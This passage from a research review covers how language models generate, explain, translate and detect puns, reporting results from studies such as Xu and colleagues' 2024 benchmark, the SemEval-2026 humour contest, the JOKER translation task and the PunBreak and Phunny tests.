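Combining ambiguity, distinctiveness and surprise makes sense because each can help rule out sentences that meet another principle but aren't puns. A vague sentence can be ambiguous, an ordinary one can be distinctive, and a misspelled one, such as the lamp sentence, can be surprising.

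Tian and colleagues also used ambiguity, distinctiveness and surprisal to evaluate their sentences. High scores would mainly show that the system did what they designed it to do. They also had people judge the sentences for success, funniness and informativeness, which better tests whether the principles produce good puns.

### Finding a pun that suits the context

All of these systems need someone to choose the pun word. In conversation, a person usually has to find one that suits the topic. Sun and colleagues (2022) included this step in the task, which they call context-situated pun generation.

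One system starts from keywords that describe a context. It looks for a pair of words or senses that could work there, then writes a sentence that includes the keywords and the pun word. For a visit to the dentist, a suitable pair might be "tooth" and "truth", as in this pun from the 2016 funniness study: "A dentist has to tell a patient the whole tooth."

The system uses T5 to write the sentences. Sun and colleagues used a program to extract context keywords from existing text. They also built a dataset by pairing SemEval's puns with different contexts, and it is available through Amazon Science's *Context-Situated Pun Generation*. Annotators marked whether each pair of words suited the context. These labels are useful because many combinations don't work, and a program that must write a pun about any word in any setting will produce many forced ones.

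One automatic measure for this system was the share of outputs that contained the required pun word. This check is useful because a model can leave the word out, but a sentence can include "tooth" without punning on "truth". Sun and colleagues also had people judge whether the sentences were successful puns.

### Which ideas large models still use

Large language models have made much of this procedure unnecessary because they can write a grammatical sentence about a greyhound without retrieving one about a man and repairing it. The older systems are now mostly of historical interest, but some of their ideas remain in use.

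The task format carries over most directly from the earlier systems. Xu and colleagues prompt large models with much the same input that the 2018 and 2022 systems received, and one version of their prompts requires certain context words, which continues the approach of AmbiPun and of Sun and colleagues. Supplying these words could still help a model that tends to reuse familiar jokes, because it has to build a new sentence around them.

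Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models specifically for puns, fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA2-7B for English and Baichuan2-7B for Chinese. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse one. The training teaches the models, in stages, to produce a valid pun structure. As with Pun-GAN's rewards, the models learn from judgements of quality, but the preferred answer can be better in ways that an ambiguity score would miss.

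The theoretical measures have been less influential. Su and colleagues list the evaluation methods for ten systems published between 2018 and 2024. Three used ambiguity, and only two used distinctiveness or surprisal. Seven measured how varied the output was, usually as the share of words or two-word phrases that weren't repeats. This can detect a system that keeps writing the same sentence, but varied sentences needn't contain any puns. Eight also had people judge whether the puns succeeded.

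Ambiguity and surprisal could help a program discard ordinary sentences before a person reads the rest, and distinctiveness might help rank the ones that remain. But for puns alone, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.41, on only 33 puns. A program that used any of these scores to choose its final pun would often reject a better one.

The scores could also miss a fault that Xu and colleagues found in large models' puns. In "The sailor's pay was docked after he struggled to dock on time", the pun word appears twice, once in each sense. Loakman and colleagues point out that this removes the surprise, since the reader never has to find a second meaning in the same word. Kao and colleagues' model ignores word order and would register only that "pay" supports one sense of "dock" and "sailor" the other, so it could give the sentence high scores for both ambiguity and distinctiveness.

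## Puns written by large language models and judged by people

The theoretical scores are too unreliable to pick out good puns, so studies of large language models mostly depend on human judgement. Researchers collect these judgements in several ways, and a model can do well under one method and badly under another.

### Ways of judging a pun

The simplest way to evaluate a model's puns is to ask people whether each sentence works as a pun and report the share that does. This success rate counts a tired pun and a brilliant one equally. It also depends on the readers, who may miss a joke or apply a strict definition. When Xu and colleagues had three English majors judge 200 human-written puns from a published collection, the judges accepted only 85 per cent.

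In many studies, people also rate how funny each pun is from 1 to 5. These ratings separate good puns from weak ones, but people use the scale differently and often disagree about what is funny. The average rating also combines how often a model's puns fail with how funny they are when they work.

Another option is to show people two jokes and ask which is funnier. Researchers can turn many such choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a number R. On the scale that chess players use, the probability that people prefer a joke from system A to one from system B is:

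P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two systems with equal ratings each win half the time against each other, and a system rated 50 points higher wins about 57 per cent of the time. The ratings are only relative, so the top-rated system may still not be funny. A joke can also win without containing a pun.

None of these methods detects copying, so a model that repeats a famous pun could do well on all of them. To check for originality, researchers have to compare the output with existing puns, and no collection contains them all.

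A language model is a much cheaper judge than paid people, but its choices may not match theirs. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) asked a model to pick the better joke in pairs that people had already compared. It agreed with people on 41 per cent of the pairs from Reddit, 32 per cent of those from a set rated by hired workers, and 37 per cent of those from the researchers' own joke-comparison site. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. Either the model tended to prefer the joke people liked less, or some of its answers, such as ties, counted as errors.

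The researchers got better results by learning from people's choices. They had a model compare each pair of jokes on 17 features, such as whether the joke has a clear punchline, and then fitted a formula that weights the features to predict which joke people prefer. The formula was right for 83, 64 and 77 per cent of the pairs in the three sets. A formula fitted to the Reddit votes, however, was right for only 51 per cent of pairs from the comparison site, about what guessing would achieve.

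### A small stock of jokes

In an early study, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and Tikhonov and Ivanov report that over 90 per cent of them repeated the same 25 jokes.

A model asked for any joke is likely to repeat a familiar one, because the jokes people have told most often are the most probable outputs. Later studies therefore usually specify words or a topic that the joke must include.

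### Recognising and explaining puns

Xu and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2023 or early 2024, on recognizing, explaining and writing puns. Llama 2, Mistral, Vicuna and OpenChat were small open models with 7 billion parameters. The other four were Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. The test material came mainly from SemEval-2017 and had 810 homographic puns, 647 homophonic puns and a set of non-puns for each type.

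The researchers tested recognition with two versions of the prompt, one asking the model whether the text was a pun and the other whether it was a non-pun. The wording should not change the model's judgement, but Gemini Pro correctly rejected only 17 per cent of the non-puns in the homographic set with the first version and 67 per cent with the second. GPT-4 Turbo's results varied much less, at 63 and 68 per cent.

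With the first wording of the prompt, all eight models recognised at least 87 per cent of the puns, so their main error was labelling other jokes and proverbs as puns. Adding a definition and six examples to the prompt raised the share of non-puns correctly rejected to 76 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and from 62 to 81 per cent for Claude 3 Opus.

To assess the models' explanations, the annotators took 100 puns of each type and checked whether each model had correctly mentioned the pun word, the alternative word and the two senses. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

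| Explanation by | Homographic: second sense | Homophonic: pun word | Homophonic: alternative word | Homophonic: second sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 42 | 69 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 | 91 | 55 | 57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92 | 95 | 84 | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93 | 96 | 90 | 85 |
| People | 95 | 97 | 97 | 93 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to identify the word that a homophonic pun alludes to but leaves out. In one joke, Tom "barked" that he had been listening to the Brandenburg Concertos, which Bach composed. The model missed "Bach" and explained the joke as a pun on "barked" and "barked", meaning the noise a dog makes and a loud way of speaking.

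An early mistake in explaining a pun can lead a model to invent a meaning for a word. In another joke, a film editor with a part-time job at a pizza parlour asks customers whether they want one "splice" or two. GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanation left out "slice" and gave "adding toppings to a pizza" as a meaning of "splice".

A model can interpret a pun correctly without naming the word, though. In one joke, the manager of a tent company tells his crew to "canvas" the area. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly explained that this could mean going door to door to promote a product, but didn't mention that this verb is normally spelled "canvass".

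The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the models' explanations with human ones. Those by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus often matched or beat the human explanations. Presentation probably helped, because the models usually named the pun word and then explained its meanings in order, while the human explanations were more casual. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 88 per cent of a sample, but it may still have been biased towards GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model.

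### Writing puns to order

The prompt for the writing task included the usual pair of words and senses, a definition of a pun and three examples, and it prohibited using the pun word more than once. In the stricter version, the models had to use context words taken from a human-written pun on the same pair.

The annotators judged 100 puns of each type from each model. These are the percentages that they accepted:

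| Writer | Homographic | Homophonic | Homographic, with context words | Homophonic, with context words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 6 | 4 | 34 | 22 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 12 | 5 | 30 | 21 |
| Mistral (7B) | 17 | 13 | 28 | 22 |
| OpenChat (7B) | 20 | 8 | 37 | 24 |
| Gemini Pro | 32 | 15 | 44 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42 | 29 | 55 | 32 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 54 | 47 | 65 | 61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 51 | 67 | 60 |
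| People | 86 | 84 | – | – |

Without context words, GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better than the specialised system that Tian and colleagues built in 2022, which had success rates of 56 and 47 per cent in a separate evaluation. Every model did worse on homophonic puns.

Xu and colleagues conclude that good context helps a model write puns, but the context words they supplied may have given away too much of the joke. Their sample prompt for the word "bore" includes the context words "carpenter", "sat", "drill" and "bored to tears". All of these appear in the human pun, "A carpenter sat on his drill and was bored to tears", which leaves the model little to invent. Testing models with context words from another source would separate the benefit of a suitable topic from the benefit of having most of the joke.

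When GPT-4 Turbo was given context words, its homographic puns averaged 2.6 for funniness and its homophonic ones 2.3, compared with 3.3 and 3.2 for the human puns. Much of this gap may come from failed attempts that weren't puns. Deliberately ordinary sentences scored about 1, and if failed attempts did too, GPT-4 Turbo's successful puns would have averaged about 3.3 and 3.2, and the successful human ones about 3.6 and 3.7. By the same calculation, the successful puns it wrote without context words averaged only 2.7 and 2.8, so it was less funny when it had to find its own setting.

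The comparison with people is also somewhat biased against the models, whose puns nobody filtered. Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that the human jokes in such tests have usually been selected, because people collect and share the ones they like.

### Using the pun word twice

Xu and colleagues noticed that models often write the pun word twice, once in each sense, or write both words of a homophonic pair. They call this lazy pun generation. One model, asked to play on "two" and "too", wrote "I tried to make puns about numbers, but two were too much to handle." In the human pun on the same pair, somebody loves a book about puns because it is "two meaningful", and the reader has to supply "too".

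The annotators had to count lazy puns as failures. To measure how common the habit was, the researchers calculated the share of sentences that use a single pun word, as nearly all human puns do:

| Writer | Homographic (%) | Homophonic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 43 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89 | 92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89 | 85 |
| People | 99 | 99 |

These figures, which are for the version without context words, suggest that lazy puns were a major problem for the weaker models but a smaller one for the best. GPT-4 Turbo broke the single-word rule in 11 per cent of its homographic sentences, while 40 per cent of the judged sample failed. So most of its failures must have had another cause, such as a second meaning that the sentence didn't support.

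The researchers suggest that models do this because expressing the two meanings in different parts of a sentence is easier. The usual definitions of a pun also don't rule it out. Stating the rule in the prompt helped only slightly, so they recommend teaching it during training, through definitions or examples.

### Checking for copies

To check for copying, Xu and colleagues compared each model-written pun with the human one for the same pair. They reduced both sentences to sets of words, ignoring differences such as "sit" and "sat", and removed all the words that the prompt had supplied. They then calculated:

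Overlap = number of words in both sets / number of words in either set

A pun counted as original if this value was less than 0.5. By this measure, the models rarely copied when given only the pair of words. They copied slightly more often when also given the context words, and larger models did so more than smaller ones.

The measure can easily miss a copy. Suppose a model gets the context words for the carpenter joke and writes "The carpenter who sat on the drill got bored to tears." After the supplied words are removed, "a", "on", "his", "and" and "was" remain from the human pun, and "the", "who", "on" and "got" remain from the model's. They share one of eight distinct words, so the overlap is 0.125 and the model's pun counts as original, although it is the same joke.

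Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also have copied a pun from outside the dataset. The low overlap scores show that the models didn't usually reproduce the exact human sentence, but they don't show that the models invented their jokes.

### Training on better and worse puns

In *Are U a Joke Master?* (2024), Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to teach a model the structure of puns in stages, each building on the one before. They also released the first dataset of Chinese homophonic and homographic puns.

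The method compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training, and adjusts the model to increase the following margin:

margin = ln[P_new(better) / P_old(better)] − ln[P_new(worse) / P_old(worse)]

Here P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the model and its frozen copy give to an answer. For "peace" and "piece", the better answer could be "When the pie was divided, everyone had a peace", and the worse one a lazy pun that prints both words. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the margin is ln 2 − ln ½, or about 1.39. The penalty that training tries to reduce is:

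loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−β × margin))]

The setting β controls how strongly a change in the margin affects the loss. This kind of training could directly discourage lazy puns, because it includes examples to avoid as well as examples to imitate.

It may work less well when the goal is simply to be funnier. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write jokes of many kinds. They first collected jokes from two larger models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen2.5-32B. To avoid getting many versions of the same obvious joke, they used prompts for six "personas" based on theories of humour. For instance, the Wordsmith looks for puns and double meanings, the Cynic mocks hypocrisy, and the Absurdist uses dream logic.

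Each persona wrote four jokes for each of 1,200 headlines and word pairs. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the 24 jokes for each prompt, and the small model then learned from the ten best. Training a small model on the output of larger ones is called distillation.

Ajayi and Mitra then tested whether preference training would improve the result. They paired jokes from the top five with jokes from the bottom five and applied direct preference optimisation. The model's rating on a benchmark of 400 prompts did not improve, at 1128 before training and 1124 after. Another method, which gave more weight to jokes rated above the average for their prompt, did slightly worse.

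This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' approach. Whether a sentence uses a word in two senses is fairly definite, and a model can learn to tell from examples. Judgments about which of two jokes is funnier are a much less reliable signal, particularly when a model makes them. The small model had also already learned from the top-ranked jokes, so the extra training may have added little.

The versions of HumorGen before and after preference training placed third and fourth among the 15 models tested. Both beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rating of 1059. But the judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which had also selected the jokes used to train HumorGen, so HumorGen would be expected to do well.

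Ajayi and Mitra repeated the ranking with a second judge, Qwen2.5 72B. The two judges put 98 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order, so the ranking is less likely to be the result of a quirk of Llama's. However, Qwen2.5 72B is a larger model from the same family as one of those that wrote the training jokes. People judged only 60 pairs of jokes, spread over 12 types of comparison, which is too few to confirm a ranking of 15 models. The benchmark also has no category for wordplay, so it can't show whether the Wordsmith's examples taught the model to write puns.

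### A contest with human votes

Larger numbers of human comparisons come from MWAHAHA, the first task in SemEval's 2026 competition. Under the rules in SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), a system has to write a joke in English, Spanish or Chinese that either contains two given words or relates to a given news headline. The word pairs are rare combinations, chosen to prevent systems from copying existing jokes, whereas Xu and colleagues tried to measure copying afterwards. A separate part of the contest asks for captions to animated images.

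Anyone on the internet could vote, and the organisers also paid annotators. Each voter saw two jokes written under the same conditions and chose the funnier one. The organisers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. According to the MWAHAHA results page, systems that are statistically indistinguishable share a rank, so several can be first.

Thirty-seven teams submitted systems to the contest described in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026). The organisers' own entry tied for first place in every part of the contest, using simple prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap Google model. Some more elaborate systems scored higher, but most of them only slightly, with overlapping margins of error.

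Tikhonov and Ivanov's system shared first place in English and Chinese and came second in Spanish. It used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to list associations with the given words or headline and combine them into jokes. It generated 50 candidates for each prompt, removed near-duplicates and chose the winner with the formula they had fitted to human preferences. They argue that current models can easily write many plausible jokes and that the hard part is choosing the best one. However, the system's English rating of 1041 (95 per cent confidence interval 1009 to 1064) was not significantly different from the simple baseline's, so the votes provide little evidence that this selection made the jokes funnier.

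The contest provides even less evidence about puns specifically, because any sort of joke could satisfy the rules and the rankings don't separate wordplay from other jokes. Including two given words in a joke is also quite different from writing a pun, where one word has to have two meanings.

The teams treated wordplay very differently. *Aba_team at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a system that plans each joke before writing it and has separate guidelines for puns, satire and irony. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a prompt instructing the model to avoid jokes that rely on timing or phonetics, which would rule out most homophonic puns. Avoiding them may be a sensible way to win votes if such puns often fail, but it also means the contest didn't test them.

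The models known to be behind the leading entries all came out in 2025. For puns on a given pair of words, Xu and colleagues' 2024 ratings are probably still the most detailed human evidence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones likely succeed more often than Xu and colleagues found.

### Translating a pun by writing a new one

Translation provides some newer evidence about puns, because a translator usually has to write a new pun with a similar meaning, using other words that can support two readings. Occasionally the original carries over. The joke about the banker who lost interest works in French because *intérêt* has the same two senses.

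*Overview of the CLEF 2025 JOKER Task 2* (Ermakova, Bosser and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in translating English puns into French. Nine teams submitted 52 sets of translations. A native French speaker studying for a master's degree in translation judged the results for 50 puns. A translation succeeded if it kept at least part of the meaning and contained wordplay, and 37.5 per cent of the 1,297 translations succeeded.

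The two most successful systems came from Taylor, Herbert and Sana (2026), in *Pun Intended*. Their guided system works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies the English pun word, decides whether the pun is homographic or homophonic, and lists synonyms for each of its two meanings.
2. A model translates the pun word and the synonyms into French.
3. A program searches for French words that are close to one meaning and sound like a word for the other. It then repeats the search with the meanings swapped.
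4. A model writes a French pun using these candidates. If the translated pun word happens to have both meanings in French, it builds the sentence around that word. Otherwise it looks for another word with two suitable senses or, for a homophonic pun, two French words that sound alike.

The multi-agent system adds criticism. Four prompts make a language model act as separate evaluators, which score a translation for equivalence to the original (0 to 2), quality (0 to 2), emotion (0 or 1) and naturalness (0 to 4). The model uses their comments to revise the translation until the average score reaches 2 or it has tried five times. The highest possible average is 2.25, so a translation can lose only one of the nine available points and still pass.

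One of the system's successes was a joke in which Tom says "That makes 144" grossly, a gross being 144. In the French version, he says that it makes *douze au carré* ("twelve squared"), and he says it *carrément*, which means "bluntly" but contains *carré*, the word for "square". The French doesn't translate the number or the adverb literally, but the joke works the same way.

The table shows Taylor and colleagues' systems alongside Google Translate. The contest judge assessed only 42 translations from each of their systems. The last column gives a separate, automatic count of how many of 1,682 translations put the wordplay on the same words as a human translation.

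| System | Judged | Successful | Same pun location |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, simple version | 42 | 12 | 18 |
| Mistral Medium, simple version | 42 | 20 | 60 |
| Google Translate | 50 | 25 | 111 |
| o4-mini, guided | 42 | 36 | 132 |
| o4-mini, multi-agent | 42 | 37 | 156 |

The multi-agent system comes first under both calculations of its success rate. Taylor and colleagues give the rate as 88 per cent (37 out of 42), and Ermakova and colleagues give it as 74 per cent because they divide by all 50 puns.

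The simple version already asked for a French pun instead of a literal translation, and another model checked that the output was a pun. With the same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the guided system had three times as many successes. Adding the evaluators produced only one more success, though it made a somewhat larger difference on the automatic measure. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding suitable French words before writing, much as AmbiPun did better by choosing its context words first.

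The success rates are probably higher than they would be for puns in general. In the 2023 contest, the best system translated only 6 per cent of the puns successfully. Google Translate succeeded with 50 per cent in 2025 without any method for wordplay, so many of the 50 judged puns probably carried over into French, like the one about the banker. In addition, one person made all the judgements.

Automatic measures of translation quality ranked the systems in nearly the opposite order. On BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, the multi-agent system scored 21 points and the top system scored 43. The judge accepted only 21 of the top BLEU system's 50 translations. Writing a new pun lowers a translation's BLEU score because it requires words that the human translation doesn't use.

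The location measure did much better, correlating at 0.84 with the number of successes. A good pun still scores nothing on this measure if no human translator chose the same words. The multi-agent system matched a human pun location in only 9 per cent of its translations, far below its success rate with the judge.

The standard for a successful pun also differs between studies. One English joke in the contest has a geneticist teaching students to "mendel" defective genes, a play on "mend" and Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics. The only successful French translation came from the guided system and has the geneticist teaching the students to darn their *jeans* and their *gènes*. Xu and colleagues' annotators would have had to reject this as a lazy pun because it contains both similar-sounding words.

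## Detecting and explaining puns when the wording is altered

Pun detection is easier to study than pun translation, because researchers can compare a model's answers with a set of labels, while a person has to judge whether a translated pun works. But the scores are only as informative as the labelled texts, and for years most of those texts came from a single collection.

### The SemEval-2017 puns

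The SemEval-2017 collection has 4,030 short English texts, some with a homographic or homophonic pun and some without. Competitors had to detect the puns, locate the pun words and match them with their senses. According to Zangari and Marcuzzo, the competing systems did well at detection, moderately well at location and badly at matching senses. Researchers, including Xu and colleagues in their 2024 study, have reused the collection ever since.

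High detection scores on these texts can be misleading, because many of the puns follow a template. The collection has more than a hundred jokes about people who never die, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." In another series, the pun is in the adverb describing how a character called Tom says something, as when he speaks "cannily" about a film festival in the south of France.

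Zangari and Marcuzzo trained a simple classifier on short sequences of words and picked six patterns from the sequences it relied on most: "Old ... never die, they just", "Tom", "When the", "She was only a ... daughter, but", "Doctor, Doctor" and "used to ... but". In their test set, which comes from a cleaned-up version of the SemEval data, 171 of the 173 texts with one of these patterns are puns.

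A model could label these texts correctly without understanding the jokes. But the texts make up only 13 per cent of the test set, and leaving them out lowered the language models' F1 scores by just 2 or 3 points. The effect of memorisation is harder to measure. Puns circulate online in many versions, so models may have seen the test items, or close copies, during training.

Zangari and Marcuzzo fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,071 of the cleaned-up texts. It had an F1 of 92.5 (out of 100) on the 1,341 test texts, even though the training and test texts had no pun words or alternative words in common. On the 128 newly collected puns and their rewritten non-puns, its F1 was only 64.0, slightly below the 67 that a detector would get by calling everything a pun. It scored 65.7 on 632 puns from a collection called JOKER, paired with non-puns that differ by one word. RoBERTa had evidently learned to tell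 SemEval's puns from SemEval's non-puns, perhaps by separating joke templates from proverbs, and this barely helped with other texts.

Large language models' scores fell much less. The researchers tested seven models, with prompts ranging from one that asked only a yes-or-no question to one that defined puns, gave six examples and asked for the pun word and alternative word. With the best prompt for each collection, GPT-4o scored 93.0 on the SemEval texts, 86.9 on the new texts and 83.3 on JOKER. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.3, 79.1 and 79.2.

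### Puns and non-puns in the same template

To test the effect of templates, Zangari and Marcuzzo built PunnyPattern, which has 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each of the six patterns. One pun is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke." In the matching non-pun, the comedian's life "became chaotic".

GPT-4o's precision on PunnyPattern was 79.7 per cent, 18.2 points lower than on the SemEval test set, while its recall was 9.4 points higher, at 88.1 per cent. All seven models had lower precision and higher recall on PunnyPattern. Zangari and Marcuzzo conclude that models tend to process familiar patterns superficially and label any text containing one as a pun.

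However, PunnyPattern's non-puns differ from SemEval's in two ways. They share a template with real puns, and they are altered jokes, whereas many of SemEval's are unrelated sayings. JOKER helps separate the effects of these two differences, because its non-puns are also altered jokes but few use the six patterns. The table shows the percentage of non-puns that five of the models correctly rejected when given the same prompt for all three collections. The SemEval and PunnyPattern figures are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

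| Model | SemEval, cleaned up | PunnyPattern | JOKER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 75 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 92 | 69 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 84 | 60 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82 | 53 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | 55 | 51 |

The models did about equally badly on PunnyPattern and JOKER, so most of the drop from SemEval seems to come from using altered jokes as non-puns, and little from the patterns. Results still varied by pattern. "Never die", "Doctor, Doctor" and "used to" led to many false positives, while "Tom" and "When the" did not consistently mislead the models. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest inserting the patterns into arbitrary sentences, which would better test the effect of the patterns alone.

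### Four ways to break a pun

Another of their datasets, PunBreak, changes only the pun word. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", the pun word is "dragon" and the alternative word is "drag on". "Fairy tales" supports the animal and "long" supports the verb. The researchers replaced "dragon" in four ways:

| Replacement | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Synonym of the pun word | Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern. |
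| Synonym of the alternative word | Long fairy tales have a tendency to prolong. |
| Similar-sounding nonsense | Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone. |
| Random word | Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick. |

They did this for 100 homographic and 100 homophonic puns, which gave 800 altered sentences, and added 100 randomly generated ordinary sentences as a control. The table shows the percentage of sentences each model classified correctly, using the prompt that had worked best for it in the earlier tests.

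| Model | Real puns | Similar sound | Synonym of pun word | Random word | Synonym of alternative word | Ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 32.5 | 37.3 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 90.5 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 92.8 | 19.2 | 26.3 | 32.7 | 40.5 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.0 | 11.8 | 18.2 | 21.5 | 25.3 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 10.5 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 35.3 | 84.7 |

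Even GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected only about 33 per cent of the similar-sounding replacements and 59 per cent of the synonyms of the alternative word. DeepSeek-R1 recognised almost every real pun but also accepted as puns nine out of ten sentences like the one about "brag gone".

The control shows that the models weren't just calling everything a pun. In *Words at Play*, Su, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found the same for GPT-4o on transcripts of jokes and ordinary speech. Every text it labelled a pun was one. But ordinary sentences are easy to reject because they have neither the set-up of a joke nor an out-of-place word. A model could pass this control by recognising that a sentence looks like a joke, without checking whether the joke works.

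### The reasons the models gave

Zangari and Marcuzzo also scored the word pairs that the models named. An answer got 2 points if both the pun word and the alternative word were right, 1 if only one was, and 0 if neither was or if the model had misclassified the text. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 on the newly collected texts, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 0.8 or less.

Among the puns each model recognised, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both averaged 1.5 on the new puns and 1.8 on the SemEval ones. Familiar puns may therefore be easier to explain as well as to detect. The scoring compares words rather than meanings, so it can miss a good explanation, as with the tent company's "canvas" joke in the 2024 study.

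To find out why the models saw puns in altered sentences, the researchers hired five native English speakers to check 80 false alarms each from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. The speakers judged whether the words could have the meanings the model gave, whether the sentence supported those meanings, and whether the two words looked or sounded alike. These are the numbers of model answers with each fault, and an answer could have more than one.

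| Fault | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence doesn't support a claimed meaning | 66 | 49 | 50 |
| The two words aren't similar enough | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word doesn't have the claimed meaning | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two meanings are too close | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the sentence about "wyvern", for example, a model explained the word as a pun on "wizen", to become dry or shrivelled. The definition is correct, but nothing in the sentence suggests drying out, and the annotators saw no similarity between the two words. The models usually defined words correctly, but mainly failed at judging whether the sentence gave a reader any reason to think of both meanings.

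### Other explanations for the false alarms

Zangari and Marcuzzo argue that models lack the nuanced grasp of puns that people typically have, and their paper's full title refers to an "illusion of humor understanding". However, they didn't ask people to classify the altered sentences. The five annotators saw only sentences that a model had got wrong, and were told in advance that these weren't meant to contain puns. People would probably reject "tendency to tick" more often than GPT-4o did, but the study doesn't show by how much.

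The prompt may have encouraged some of the false alarms. Its three examples of non-puns were a joke without wordplay and two proverbs, one of which was "Better go about than fall into the ditch." None was a broken pun. A model could reasonably infer that the task was to separate wordplay from other texts, and "brag gone" looks like an attempt at wordplay. Zangari and Marcuzzo mention that examples of broken puns might reduce the errors, but they didn't test this.

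They also raise the possibility that models repair the damaged joke. One altered sentence asks whether a computer-literate dog's bark would "be worse than his octet". The original word was presumably "byte", a play on "bite". DeepSeek-R1 explained that an octet is a group of eight bits and that the alternative word was "bite". "Computer literate" points to the first meaning, and the saying that a dog's bark is worse than its bite points to the second, although the annotator judged that the sentence supported neither. The model interpreted the joke quite well, even though "octet" and "bite" sound nothing alike.

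People also mentally restore altered wording. When Ichien and colleagues reversed familiar metaphors, students often explained the original version instead. Someone who reads "German sausage jokes are just the sausage" may well think of "the wurst", as GPT-4o did. A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish between recognizing the intended joke and judging that the joke works as written.

Some replacements may also have created new puns by accident. In one pun, Tom's "stock answer" is to consult an investment broker, and the researchers avoided replacing "stock" with "default" because that word also has a financial meaning. They acknowledge that they may have missed other accidental puns, and the annotators rated a few of the supposed non-puns as possible puns. One annotator gave "a circus lion won't eat clowns because they taste humorous" (originally "funny") a 1 on a scale from 0 (no pun)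 to 5. In a pilot study, the annotators' agreement across the questions was only moderate (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The strongest evidence against a complete lack of understanding is how much the results depended on the prompt. These are GPT-4o's percentages of correct answers on PunBreak with three of the prompts:

| Prompt | Real puns | Similar sound | Random word | Synonym of alternative word |
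|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 99.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| With a definition and examples | 97.2 | 12.5 | 26.2 | 32.5 |
| Also asking for the two words | 92.8 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 58.7 |

The definition and examples helped a little, and asking for the two words helped much more. GPT-4o had to answer "yes" or "no" before naming the words, so writing them out couldn't have helped it reach its answer. The request itself seems to have made the model stricter. It lost about 4 points on real puns and gained at least 20 on each kind of altered sentence in the table.

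This suggests that GPT-4o can often tell a broken pun from a real one but accepts a text as a pun on too little evidence. The explanation fits some other models less well. DeepSeek-R1 rejected only 10.5 per cent of the similar-sounding replacements even when it had to name the words and their senses. The Mistral model became less accurate when asked for the words, and its score on those replacements fell from 37 per cent with the bare question to 5 per cent.

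### A test that people also took

In *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025) supply the missing human comparison for a different kind of pun. They wrote Phunny, a collection of 350 riddles in which the answer begins with the subject of the question. The answer to the riddle in the title is "dogma".

To check that the riddles were new, they searched the web for each one and had Gemini 1.5 Flash look for it in the top ten results. They removed 20 riddles, 16 of which were about a kind of "can", such as one that is a deep valley ("canyon"). A web search can't rule out every earlier version, but the remaining riddles are less likely to be in the training data than the SemEval puns.

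The researchers made two spoiled versions of each riddle by replacing its subject, once with a related word and once with an unrelated one. For example, "What do you call a pet that thinks logically? Rational" doesn't work because the pun depends on the word "rat". They then asked models "Did you get it?" and required a reason. Twenty volunteers each answered 30 questions with the same instructions. The table gives the percentage of real riddles correctly explained and of spoiled ones correctly rejected.

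| | Real riddles explained | Spoiled riddles rejected |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 70.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 14.9 | 47.7 |
| People | 87.9 | 90.9 |

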